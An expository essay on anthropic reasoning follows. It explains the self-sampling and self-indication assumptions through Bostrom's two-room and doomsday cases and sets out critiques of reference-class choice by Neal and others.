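# The absolute self-selection assumption and reasoning from one's own position as an observer

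## What is at issue when an observer reasons from its own position?

An observer can know a great deal about the world without knowing its own position in it. A traveller with a perfect map may not know where on it she is, and a patient who wakes in a ward without a calendar may not know the date. Philosophers call beliefs about such matters self-locating beliefs. They often call the study of how to form them anthropic reasoning, a misleading name because the subject concerns observers of any kind, not just humans. The dispute is mostly about whether the bare fact that you exist, or the discovery of which observer you are, should change your opinion about the world at large, such as how a coin fell, how long a species will last or how big the universe is.

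### Two rooms and a coin

A small example contains most of the difficulty. In an otherwise empty world, there are two rooms and a machine that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, the machine creates two people, one in each room. The rooms are dark for the first hour, and during that time the two people have identical experiences. Then a lamp lights up the room's number. Everyone knows all of this from the start. If you are in one of the rooms, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads while you are still in the dark, and how confident once the lamp shows that you are in room 1?

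The case comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called it Incubator in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). In his version, people have beards of different colours, and only one person is created if the coin lands tails. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, used identical copies in identical rooms instead, with only one copy created if the coin lands heads.

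The case has two possible worlds, heads and tails, and you are uncertain about more than which one is actual. If you learned that the coin had landed tails, you would know which world was actual but still not know whether you were in room 1 or room 2. Representing this kind of ignorance requires centred worlds, which are possible worlds with one observer and one time marked in each. During the dark hour, three centred worlds are compatible with what you know: heads with you in room 1, tails with you in room 1, and tails with you in room 2.

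The time matters because a person can know different things at different times. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of the same book, Bostrom calls a brief time-segment of an observer an observer-moment. If we divide each life in the case into a dark hour and a lit hour, each person is one observer but two observer-moments, so the heads world contains two observer-moments and the tails world four. Counting people is enough for most of what follows, but the distinction will matter in one place.

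### Evidence that needs someone to receive it

Suppose you catch a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If your net cannot hold smaller fish, the catch is no evidence that the pond has none. Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* takes this example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington and extends it from instruments to observers. Our evidence is limited by what our instruments can detect, and also by the need for someone to be suitably placed to receive it. An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises from this second requirement.

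Bostrom's standard illustration is the fact that intelligent life arose on Earth. However rarely such life arises, anyone who considers this fact will live on a planet where it did, or descend from people who lived on one. Bostrom concludes that the fact fits equally well with intelligent life being rare or common on planets like Earth, provided that it would have arisen somewhere in either case. In the two-room case, the corresponding fact is that your room is occupied. Everyone in either world will report this about their own room, so the reports don't show how many rooms are full unless someone counts them.

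Compare an inspector who comes from outside. Her reasoning is uncontroversial, and it shows the rule on which everything else here depends. In Bayesian updating one starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true (its likelihood), and then divides by the sum of these products, so that the results add up to 1. The inspector begins with 1/2 for heads. She picks one of the two doors at random, opens it and finds a person. If the coin landed heads, the chance of this was 1/2, since she might have picked the empty room. If it landed tails, the chance was 1. Her products are 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for heads and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for tails, so her new probability for heads is

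(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

For the inspector, an occupied room is evidence of tails because she could have found an empty one. You could not have found your own room empty, and the two main rules for self-locating belief differ on whether its being occupied is still evidence of tails for you.

### "Someone is here" and "I am here"

When the lamp shows a 1, you could record what you have learnt as "someone is in room 1" or as "I am in room 1". The second statement entails the first, but not vice versa. It was already certain before the lamp came on that someone would be in room 1, because the machine puts a person there whichever way the coin falls. The first statement therefore has a likelihood of 1 on both heads and tails, and updating on it leaves the probability of heads unchanged. But it was not certain that you would be in room 1, since on tails you might have been the person next door,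 so the second statement can count for or against heads. A reasonable person should use this stronger statement, because he takes account of everything relevant that he knows.

Evidence of the form "I see this, here and now" is observer-relative. Bostrom calls it indexical, after the grammatical term for words like "I" and "now". In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, he argues that cosmology needs such evidence because, if the universe is large and random enough, every possible human experience occurs to someone somewhere, if only through a freak accident of matter. His chapter *Anthropic Principles* gives an example with two theories, one on which the temperature of the cosmic background radiation is about 2.7 kelvin and another on which it is 3.1. In a vast enough universe, both make it practically certain that someone observes 2.7, so the fact that someone does cannot help astronomers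 choose between them. But astronomers also have the more specific evidence that *we* observe 2.7.

To use that, they need to know how probable it is, on each theory, that we would be among the observers who see this value. Bayes' rule takes such likelihoods as given and does not supply them. In the two-room case, the missing likelihood is the probability that you are in room 1 if the coin landed tails. The coin toss determined how many people there would be, but no chance process then determined which of them would be you.

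### The self-sampling assumption

Bostrom fills the gap with the self-sampling assumption, or SSA. Under SSA, one should reason as if one were "a random sample" of the observers in a certain group, which he calls one's reference class. Here we may take the reference class to be everybody whom the machine creates. SSA does not require that any real lottery took place, and the imaginary draw is only from the observers who actually exist in one's world. One first assigns probabilities to the worlds in the ordinary way, and then divides the probability of each world among the people in it.

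In the dark, then, the coin is fair and each world contains at least one person, so your existing at all is no news. Heads has probability 1/2 and so has tails. On heads the only person is in room 1, so the probability that you are in room 1, given heads, is 1. On tails one person out of two is there, so the corresponding probability is 1/2. When the lamp shows a 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(heads | room 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

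When you learn that you are in room 1, your credence in the world where you could not have been anywhere else rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

### The self-indication assumption

The self-indication assumption (SIA) starts from a different idea, that if more people exist, there are more chances for one of them to be you. According to SIA, your existence favours worlds in proportion to the number of observers in them who, for all you can tell, could be you. Armstrong's equivalent formulation says that you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers who, as far as you know, might exist, weighted by their probability of existing.

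In the dark, the heads world has a prior probability of 1/2 and one person who could be you, which gives it a weight of 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The tails world has the same prior and two such people, so its weight is 1/2 × 2 = 1. Dividing by the total, we get

P(heads) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.

Once you see the 1, the likelihoods are the same as before, 1 on heads and 1/2 on tails, but they now meet different priors:

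P(heads | room 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2.

A shorter argument gives the same answer. Under the lamp, each world contains exactly one person who could be you, the one in room 1, so the number of people in each world no longer affects the probabilities, and the fair coin makes each world equally likely.

| Centred world | SSA, dark | SSA, after seeing "1" | SIA, dark | SIA, after seeing "1" |
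|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, room 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, room 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, room 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

### Why not one half both times?

Bostrom shows that anyone who updates by Bayes' rule cannot coherently answer 1/2 both in the dark and in the light. Many people's first reaction is to give that answer and dismiss both rules as too clever, because the coin was fair and a number on a wall has no influence on coins. But if the lamp had shown a 2, you would have known for certain that the coin landed tails. Since that discovery would lower the probability of heads to zero, seeing a 1 must raise it, or your probability in the dark would not be a proper average of the probabilities you expected to have in the light. In symbols, P(heads | room 1) equals P(heads) divided by P(room 1), and in the dark P(room 1) is less than 1. The probability of heads can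 be 1/2 before the lamp is lit, as under SSA, or afterward, as under SIA, but not both. Armstrong describes the same conflict in the closely related Sleeping Beauty problem, where one sleeper wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking, instead of one or two people coming into being.

Bostrom himself later used observer-moments to look for a way around this. In *Observation Selection Theory* he points out that the person under the lamp has lost a piece of knowledge as well as gained one. The person no longer knows "this is a moment at which I am ignorant of my room", because it is no longer true. So his new opinion need not be his old opinion updated on one extra fact, and with a suitably narrow reference class for the lit moments he can assign 1/2 both times. Whether one may narrow the reference class in this way is a hard question.

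Counting cases does not settle which rule is right either. A thousand separate worlds like this, with heads in 500 of them, would contain 1,500 people. A third of those people, and half of the 1,000 in a room 1, would be in heads worlds. These are the SIA figures. If we instead choose a world at random and then a person within it, half our choices should fall in heads worlds. In a thousand such choices, we should expect to pick someone in room 1 about 750 times, and about 500 of those picks, or two thirds, would be in heads worlds. These are the SSA figures. As Armstrong observes of Sleeping Beauty, the long-run frequency supports either answer, depending on whether we count guesses or experiments.

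The inspector arrived at 1/3 because she treated the occupant behind a randomly chosen door much as a person who accepts SIA treats his own existence. Suppose instead that a guide who knows which rooms are full takes her to an occupant chosen at random. She learns nothing from finding somebody there, so she stays at 1/2, and if the door turns out to be number 1, she moves to 2/3, as under SSA. Your own position doesn't quite match either case, since nobody opened a door and found you, and that is why the disagreement has been so hard to resolve.

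Both rules become harder to accept as the number of people grows. If tails creates N people in N numbered rooms, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 at first and N/(N + 1) once you see that you are in room 1. With a million people on tails, seeing that room number makes you almost certain that a fair coin landed heads. Under SIA, the probability of heads is 1/(N + 1) before you see the number and 1/2 afterwards, so you start out almost certain of tails merely because you exist. The Doomsday argument relies on the same shift that SSA produces here, treating our position early in human history as evidence that the history will be short. SIA cancels that argument, as Bostrom acknowledges, but he thinks SIA is too implausible for this to justify accepting it.

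### A few names

Writers use these names loosely. Bostrom originally used "SIA" only for the supplement, the advice to favour hypotheses with many observers, which he applied together with SSA to get 1/3 and then 1/2. Armstrong uses "SIA" for the whole combined rule, which he reports is the most common usage, and the calculations above follow it. The computer scientist Hal Finney, in his *Summary of UDASSA*, writes "Self Selection Assumption" where Bostrom has "self-sampling assumption", but the initials and the basic idea are the same. The cosmologist Brandon Carter, who coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974, also used "self-selection" when he later suggested that "observer self-selection principle" might have been a better choice. Finney's *absolute* self-selection assumption is a separate variant, on which your present observer-moment counts as drawn from all observer-moments by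 one overall distribution.

Bostrom put forward SSA in his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000). He also discussed SIA there under that name, though the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks had suggested the idea behind it in 1992. Other people later proposed the absolute assumption. One of them, Finney, describes SSA as the older rule and says that some of the ideas behind his account came from the computer engineer Wei Dai.

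## Why did Bostrom propose random sampling of observers, and then of moments?

The self-sampling assumption supplies the likelihood that Bayes' rule requires, but other rules could supply one too. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) defends this one by describing imaginary cases in which it gives the answer that most people already accept, and by arguing that cosmologists need something like it to test any theory of a very large universe. He also spends much of the book on the rule's problems, which led him to replace it with a rule about observer-moments.

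### Prisoners and emeralds

*Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* opens with a case called Dungeon, in which the world consists of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this, but none can see the outside of his own cell. Under SSA, each prisoner should be 90 per cent confident that his cell is blue, because that is the proportion of observers in blue cells. Most people Bostrom has asked agree.

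He also has an argument for those who don't. If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win, whereas if they toss coins to decide, about fifty do. This comparison alone doesn't show that betting on blue is the best rule, because all hundred would win if they followed a list of names and true colours, with Harry Smith betting on red, Geraldine Truman on blue, and so on. But while the prisoners know how many cells of each colour there are, they can't tell this list from the countless others that pair names with colours differently, and on average those do no better than a coin toss.

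The odds matter too, since a prisoner who is certain his cell is blue will also bet on blue. Suppose each prisoner will buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if his cell is blue, at a price in pounds equal to his credence that it is. If every prisoner's credence is 0.95, a bookmaker can sell each of them a ticket, for £95 in total, and pay out only £90. If it is 0.8, he can buy a ticket from each of them, for £80 in total, and collect £90. Any shared credence other than 0.9 gives the bookmaker a sure profit from the prisoners as a group. Bostrom adds that a single prisoner who took part many times would also lose on average at any other odds. That assumes he would be in a blue cell about nine times in ten, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

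SSA applies even if no real lottery assigned the prisoners to their cells. They may have been there since the beginning of the universe, and the laws of nature may have determined who is in which cell, as long as the prisoners cannot work out the arrangement from those laws.

Everyone in Dungeon is alive at the same time, but in Emeralds, a case Bostrom takes from the philosopher John Leslie, people live in different centuries. Three people receive an emerald in one century, and five thousand other people receive one several centuries later. You have an emerald and know about the plan, but you don't know which century you live in. If everybody with an emerald bets on the later century, five thousand win and three lose. Under SSA, your credence that you live in the later century should be 5000/5003, or about 99.94 per cent.

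Leslie also has a variant, Two Batches, in which the three people are all of one sex and the five thousand are all of the other. A woman who knows only this, and that she is one of these people, concludes that the large batch was almost certainly female. Leslie rejects the objection that, because her genes are female, she had to find herself female whichever batch was large. If he is right, men can belong to her reference class even though she knows she is not a man.

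### The same intuition about green balls

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, replaces the people in Emeralds with green balls. One group has three balls and the other has five thousand, and you hold a ball without knowing which group it came from. It very probably came from the larger group, and the probability is again 5000/5003 if you treat it as a random sample from all the green balls. Under what Burock calls the General Sampling Assumption, when nobody has specified how an object was selected, we should reason as if it had been picked at random from all the objects in its reference class. SSA is then the special case in which the objects are observers, and he sees no reason why observers should need a separate principle.

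The objection weakens what the answer to Emeralds can prove, without disputing the answer itself. If people would judge a ball in the same way, their judgment about Emeralds is no evidence for a special rule about observers. That judgment may also depend, as judgments about balls do, on an unstated assumption about how the selection was made. Burock illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a single marble and the other a hundred. If someone picks a box at random and then shows you a marble from it, each box is equally likely to be the source. If she instead picks a marble at random from both boxes combined, the odds are a hundred to one in favour of the fuller box.

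Emeralds resembles the pooled marbles because both groups of people exist at some time. In the two-room case, only one of two possible populations ever exists, so confidence about Emeralds doesn't justify confidence about this case. Bostrom recognises that the varying total number of people is a new element and argues separately for SSA there. He shows that nobody can coherently answer 1/2 both before and after the lamp comes on, but a person who accepts SIA is also coherent.

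Burock's own view is that whether your position is evidence depends on what was certain beforehand. Suppose God tosses a coin. On heads he creates one person in a red jacket, and on tails he creates one person in a red jacket and a million in blue. Your red jacket is no evidence about the coin if it was certain from the start that you would find yourself in red, but it may be evidence for heads if you knew only that you would have a jacket of some colour. The story of the emeralds doesn't show which of these cases applies to a person who learns her place in human history.

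### A universe in which every observation occurs

The argument from cosmology doesn't rely on intuitions about large and small groups, so the green balls example weakens it less. Black holes emit radiation at random, and a given black hole has a minute probability of emitting any physical object, such as a boot, a computer or a human brain in a particular state. Molecules in a cloud of gas could also collide by chance and form a brain. *Anthropic Principles* calls observers who arise like this freak observers. They can be ignored in a small universe. But in an infinite universe with infinitely many black holes, for any number, the probability is 1 that some brain somewhere has the experience of reading that number off an instrument.

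Let B be the statement that the universe is this large, T a theory about it, and E the statement that someone makes a certain observation. By Bayes' rule,

P(T | E and B) = P(T | B) × P(E | T and B) / P(E | B).

In a big enough universe (B), someone makes the observation (E) whether or not a theory T is true, so P(E | T and B) and P(E | B) are both practically 1, and the probability of T does not change. The problem extends well beyond cosmology, because T could be any empirical theory, such as that a certain drug works. It also differs from the old worry that we might be brains in vats, because deluded observers of every kind do exist if the universe is as large as cosmologists think. We can then learn nothing from the mere fact that an observation occurs somewhere.

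Astronomers evidently learn from their instruments, so Bostrom concludes that their evidence must be observer-relative. Under SSA, the likelihood of that evidence on a theory is the proportion of observers who make the observation if the theory is true. Suppose again that one theory puts the background radiation at 2.7 kelvin and another at 3.1, and that on either theory one observer in a billion is a freak observer who sees the other theory's value. The probability of our seeing 2.7 is then almost 1 if the true value is 2.7 and one in a billion if it is 3.1. If the two theories were equally probable beforehand, seeing 2.7 makes the first about a billion times as probable as the other.

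This shows that science in a very large universe needs some rule for self-locating evidence, but SSA isn't the only candidate. If the two theories predict equal numbers of observers, SIA favours the 2.7 theory just as strongly, because it compares how many people could be us under each theory. The argument is most pressing if the universe is infinite, but then infinitely many observers see 2.7 and infinitely many see 3.1, so "the proportion of observers" has no plain meaning. Bostrom suggests in *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of his book, that one would have to work with the density of observers in space, but he doesn't take the idea further.

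Burock would reject this repair. He regards measurements of the background radiation as ordinary physical evidence, and he holds that physical theories have no term for a first-person observer and so assign no probability to "I observe 2.7". But if every possible reading of every instrument occurs somewhere, "a measurement gave 2.7" no longer distinguishes between theories. The General Sampling Assumption, which he also formulates for observations of objects but does not commit himself to, would solve the problem in the same way as SSA.

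### The doomsday argument

SSA has consequences that are hard to accept when we apply it to our own place in history. Suppose that humans are the only observers there will ever be, and number them in order of birth. Your number, or birth rank, is roughly 60 billion. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) compares the hypothesis that 200 billion humans will ever live with the hypothesis that 200 trillion will.

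On either hypothesis somebody has your birth rank. But under SSA you are equally likely to have any of the ranks that exist, which gives

P(rank 60 billion | 200 billion humans) = 1/200 billion

P(rank 60 billion | 200 trillion humans) = 1/200 trillion.

Your rank is therefore a thousand times as probable on the smaller total. If the two totals were equally probable to begin with, then, after we cancel the common factor,

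P(200 billion humans | rank 60 billion) = (1/2 × 1000) / (1/2 × 1000 + 1/2 × 1) = 1000/1001,

or about 99.9 per cent. Bostrom's own example starts from an optimistic 5 per cent for the smaller total, and the result is still 98 per cent.

The shift comes entirely from learning that one's birth rank is low. A person with no idea of her rank would stay at 1/2, so the argument doesn't assume that small populations are generally more likely. It also doesn't replace ordinary evidence about asteroids and nuclear weapons, which the prior already includes. People find it hard to accept that a single fact, known to anyone with a rough idea of history, can outweigh so much of that evidence.

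A natural objection is that we shouldn't treat ourselves as random because, unlike the prisoners in Dungeon, we know where in history we are. Bostrom answers with the example of an urn. A coin toss has determined whether it holds one ball, numbered 1, or a hundred balls, numbered 1 to 100. You draw a ball and see that it is number 1. Although you now know the number, you are still right to treat the ball as a random draw and infer, at odds of a hundred to one, that the urn held only one ball. But the ball was actually drawn from the urn, and critics of the doomsday argument deny that anything comparable happened to us.

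### Adam, Eve and the deer

In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom next applies the same reasoning to the beginning of history, where it looks much worse. Adam and Eve are the only people so far, and they know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them that they can sleep together without fear of pregnancy, because it would be very unlikely for them to be the first two people out of billions. If Eve would otherwise have an even chance of conceiving, SSA puts the chance at less than one in a billion.

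Leslie, who defends the doomsday argument, does not accept the serpent's argument. He thinks such reasoning works smoothly only if the relevant part of the future is already almost settled. Bostrom considers determinism irrelevant, and adds that we can still ask what Eve should believe if she knew her world was deterministic.

In Lazy Adam, the couple have a foolproof way of producing a child, and Adam is tired of hunting. They firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary chance of this is, say, one in ten thousand. If a deer comes, there will only ever be two people, and Adam is certain to be one of the first two. If no deer comes and the human total reaches two billion, the probability that he would be among the first two is one in a billion. So

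P(deer) = (10⁻⁴ × 1) / (10⁻⁴ × 1 + 0.9999 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.99999,

and Adam can stay in bed. He can even repeat the trick, though the number of descendants that he has to threaten the world with grows quickly. For ten mornings it is about 10⁴⁰.

Bostrom denies that SSA gives Adam the power to summon deer by an act of will, though it appears to. The calculation shows what Adam has reason to expect, and a rational person can expect something that doesn't happen. An outsider who knew the same facts about the world but did not belong to Adam's reference class would still put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand.

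Bostrom uses a simplified version of the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals to work out what would have happened if Adam had tried it. We look for the possible world in which Adam makes his resolution and which otherwise most resembles ours in its laws and in its history up to that time. In that world the deer are wherever they would have been anyway, and almost certainly none comes near the cave.

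Adam can follow this reasoning but can't use it, because he doesn't know that we will exist. We know that many people came after him, so any such scheme of his must have failed. If Adam knew this too, he would be certain that his resolution would bring no deer. His resolution is a sign that a deer is coming, not a cause, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. He goes wrong in the same way as the ten prisoners in Dungeon who are in red cells but bet on blue. SSA works for most of the people who use it, but Adam is an exception.

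Bostrom gives another version that is closer to something people could actually do. In the year 2100, an all-powerful and very stable world government, UN++, learns of a series of possible nearby gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90 per cent chance of occurring. It resolves that for every burst that occurs, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever have lived. Under SSA, it can then be confident that the bursts will not happen. We could set up such a government, but that doesn't mean we already have power over distant stars, because if nobody ever does so, it remains false that doing so would have prevented the bursts. Anyone who accepts SSA should also think it extremely unlikely that the plan will ever go ahead, since then either the bursts would have to fail to occur despite their high probability, or we would have to be among the very earliest of an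 enormous number of people.

This removes the apparent magic, but Adam is still confident that a deer will come, although he knows exactly how rarely deer go by. The same discomfort arises in Quantum Joe, a case without biblical characters. An amateur scientist who is alone in the universe builds a device that outputs a random digit, and connects it to a machine that will make ten thousand copies of him unless the digit is 0. According to quantum physics, the chance of a 0 is one in ten, but under SSA Joe should be more than 99.9 per cent sure of it. Bostrom argues that Joe can consistently accept the physics, because an objective chance does not depend on what someone knows about his own position. But he concedes that the advice to Eve, Adam and Joe is deeply counterintuitive, and he looked for a rule that would not require it.

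### Sampling moments instead of people

A person can be unsure what time it is as well as who she is, and SSA deals only with the second kind of uncertainty. Under the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), you treat your present observer-moment as a random draw from all the observer-moments in its reference class. *Observation Selection Theory* illustrates this with Mr Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another, and he can't remember how long he has been anywhere. Because there is only one observer, SSA gives no answer about which room he is in now. Under SSSA, his credence that he is in the first room should always be 2/3, because two thirds of his moments are there. This holds whether a moment lasts five seconds or five minutes, as long as all moments have the same length.

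For the general case, Bostrom has what he calls the observation equation. Let e be your total evidence, including what you know about your own position, and let h be any hypothesis. Collect every possible observer-moment that has evidence e, in whichever possible world it occurs. For each such moment m, let P(w_m) be the prior probability of its world, and let n_m be the number of observer-moments in that world that belong to its reference class. Then

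P(h | e) = [sum of P(w_m)/n_m over the moments with evidence e in worlds where h is true] / [sum of P(w_m)/n_m over all the moments with evidence e].

Dividing by n_m represents the random sampling, since each moment in a class of n has a one-in-n chance of being yours. The denominator of the whole fraction only makes the probabilities of rival hypotheses add up to 1. If h is a statement about your position, such as "I am in room 1", the sum in the numerator covers the moments for which h is true. Bostrom also gives a version that assigns each moment an additional weight. He meant it for certain many-worlds interpretations of quantum physics, but he notes that it could also give clearer or more intense moments a greater share.

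In the two-room example, the lamp has come on and a woman has learned that she is in room 1. Only two possible moments have her evidence, one in the heads world and one in the tails world, and each world has a prior of 1/2. Her credence in heads depends on what else is in her reference class.

Suppose that it holds all the moments after the lamp comes on. In the heads world there is only one of these, so her moment there contributes 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2. In the tails world there are two, since the person in room 2 has a lamp as well, and her moment contributes 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4. This gives

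P(heads | room 1) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3,

the same answer as SSA. Adding the dark hour to the class would halve both contributions and leave the result unchanged.

Suppose instead that her class holds only moments at which a person knows that she is in room 1. The neighbour drops out, so the class has one member in each world, and the calculation becomes

P(heads | room 1) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2.

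During the dark hour, the answer was 1/2 under any of these arrangements, as long as all the dark moments are in the same class. She may therefore answer 1/2 both times, because under the lamp she has lost one piece of knowledge and gained another.

### Resisting the doomsday argument

The same choice of class removes the doomsday shift. If your reference class contains only the moments at which someone knows that her birth rank is about 60 billion, the number of moments in it, k, is the same whether the human total is 200 billion or 200 trillion, because people born later add none. With equal priors, each moment contributes 1/2 ÷ k, so together they contribute 1/2 on either hypothesis, and the probability of the smaller total stays at 1/2. If the class instead contains the moments of all humans, and people live equally long on both hypotheses, each contribution is a thousand times smaller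 on the larger total, and the probability of the smaller total is again 1000/1001.

For the same reason, Adam can't count on a deer coming to him and has to hunt. While he waits, he doesn't know whether a deer will come, but any descendants will know that none did. If his moments of waiting and their moments belong to different reference classes, his class is the same size whether or not a deer comes, so the chance of one remains one in ten thousand.

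Bostrom defends drawing the classes this way by pointing out that they reflect what people know about the question at issue. A person in the dark doesn't know her room, a person who sees a 1 knows it but is still unsure about the coin, and a person who sees a 2 can deduce how the coin fell. Sorting people by such differences, unlike sorting them by hair length, isn't arbitrary. Bostrom says this makes the narrower class permissible but not compulsory. He prefers it because the wide class leads to the conclusions about Adam, UN++ and Joe, and anyone who can accept those may keep the wide class and the doomsday argument with it. In the abstract of his thesis, he explains that he used such results to construct a version of SSA that avoids them while still meeting the needs of science.

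However, science would not work if we put people in different classes whenever they know different things about the question. Someone whose instrument shows 2.7 knows something relevant to the temperature of the background radiation that someone whose instrument shows 3.1 does not. If we put them in different classes, the numbers cancel as they did for the doomsday argument. Each theory keeps its prior probability, however many or few observers it predicts with our evidence, so astronomical observations again can't help us choose between theories. Bostrom proves this for the narrowest possible class, which holds only moments that you could not tell apart from your own, and he rejects that class for this reason. He therefore has to keep the deluded astronomer in our class while allowing us to leave out our remote descendants, although both differ from us in relevant knowledge.

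In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom finds a difference between the two cases that doesn't come from the paradoxes. The inference from our instruments to the 2.7 theory needs a reference class only slightly wider than the narrowest one. If the true value is 2.7, the evidence of ordinary observers clusters closely around ours. If it is 3.1, the only observers with evidence like ours are freak observers, whose experiences are spread evenly by chance over all the slightly different ones a brain might have. So even among moments almost identical to our own, the share that match ours exactly is far greater on the 2.7 theory. Nearly any reference class supports this inference, whereas the doomsday argument works only with a rather special set of classes, which must include people who know that they have very different birth ranks. Bostrom takes the first inference's robustness as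 a mark of scientific rigour.

That is an independent reason to trust the astronomer's inference more than the doomsayer's, but it doesn't give people who already use a wide reference class a reason to stop. Bostrom suspects that the choice of class will always be partly subjective, as he thinks the choice of ordinary prior probabilities is. If so, two reasonable people could agree on all the facts about asteroids, weapons and past births and still disagree about how many more births to expect.

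## Which observers belong in the reference class?

Suppose that two possible worlds, A and B, are equally likely before you take your own position into account. Each contains exactly one observer with your evidence. World A has one other human in it, and world B has nine others. If your reference class is all humans, your evidence belongs to one member in two if A is actual, and to one in ten if B is. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA),

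P(A | your evidence) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/10) = 5/6.

If the class is everyone who shares your evidence, it has one member in either world. Both likelihoods are then 1, and the probability of A stays at 1/2.

Suppose we add a million animals to each world and include them in the reference class with the humans. The class now has 1,000,002 members in A and 1,000,010 in B, so your evidence is almost equally improbable in both, and the probability of A is 1,000,010/2,000,012, or about 0.500002. Counting the animals removes nearly all the support for A, even though they are equally numerous in both worlds and you have learnt nothing new about humans. SSA doesn't settle which answer is right, because you can apply it only after you have chosen a class.

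### Classes that are too narrow or too wide

A reference class can be so narrow that it prevents evidence from favoring one hypothesis over another. In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) consider treating yourself as a random sample from the five-toed bipeds. You would have to be certain in advance that you had five toes, and no later discovery could change that. A feature that every member of the class has in every world cannot count for or against any world. If the class included only observers with exactly your evidence, none of that evidence could count, which is why Bostrom rejected this class for a universe so large that every observation occurs somewhere.

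If we widen the class to include rocks, being alive becomes strong evidence that rocks are rare compared with living things, which Dorr and Arntzenius also call absurd. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives a less far-fetched example. In it, you are convinced that only our solar system has planets and that no more than 10¹² humans will ever live. You think there may also be intelligent beings on Jupiter, and that if so, there will be 10¹⁶ of them. If your class is all intelligent observers, finding yourself human divides the odds in favour of the Jupiter-beings by about 10,000 before anybody has looked at Jupiter.

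In another of Neal's cases, you live among a hundred people in the highest village in the world and can't tell whether the world's population is a few million or a few billion. If the reference class is all humans, living in that village multiplies the odds of the smaller figure against the larger by about a thousand. In both cases, as in the doomsday argument, the class includes the beings whose number is in question.

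A reference class of moderate width also has no clear boundary. Neal asks whether "human" covers earlier species of the genus *Homo*, or the great apes. If apes belong only when they are clever enough, our estimate of humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy will depend on research into whether apes can learn language. Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, and the comparison holds formally, since changing either one multiplies the weight of each world by some factor. But Neal objects that a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas the decision to count apes expresses at most an ethical judgment, which shouldn't affect what we believe about the galaxy.

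### Beauty and the Prince

Neal also tests reference classes by asking whether two people with the same information would agree. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails. Neal adds a Prince who sleeps in the same room, has the same memory loss, and wakes twice however the coin lands. When he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because he was certain to find her awake on tails but had only a 1/2 chance of doing so on heads. If Beauty uses SSA with only her own wakings in the class, she gives heads a probability of 1/2. The two then disagree even though they have the same information and can discuss it for as long as they like.

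They will agree if they both use the class of all wakings by either of them. On heads there are three of these, one of which is Beauty's, and on tails there are four, two of which are hers. So Beauty's probability for heads is

(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/4) = 2/5,

and the Prince arrives at the same figure. But a second Prince would change it to 3/8, although his presence has no bearing on the coin. If the class contains a great many wakings by other people, the answer settles at about 1/3, because the class is then almost the same size whether the coin landed heads or tails.

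The self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours worlds in proportion to the number of observers who could be you, also gives one third. Worlds A and B each contain one observer who could be you, so SIA gives 1/2 there, and SSA gives almost exactly the same answer when the reference class is full of animals. In general, the larger the share of the class made up of observers whose number is the same whichever answer is true, the closer SSA comes to SIA.

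This weakens the doomsday argument too. Suppose we are sure that many other intelligent species exist, and know how the total populations of such species vary. Neal points out that SSA, with all intelligent observers in the reference class, then produces no doomsday shift for humanity. We are more likely to belong to a species with a large total population, which cancels the effect of our low birth rank. The shift returns if we don't know how long intelligent species usually last, since the size of the whole class is then uncertain.

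### A minimum width

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, require the reference class to be at least as wide as the population in question. Their method, full indexical conditioning, multiplies the probability that a particular person exists by the probability that she would be selected from her class.

Their example is Alice, who was born in Wales but has spent her whole life in a jail cell and has no idea how many people live in Wales or the United States. Each Welsh person has some tiny probability ε of being Alice in every detail. With the people of both countries in the class, the likelihood of her evidence is

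(N_Wales × ε) × 1/(N_Wales + N_USA),

which is proportional to the Welsh share of the combined population. If she began by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, her probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If she wants to know what share of the United Kingdom is Welsh, her class must include the whole United Kingdom. A class containing only Alice would remove the second factor, and her evidence would then simply favour a large number of Welsh people.

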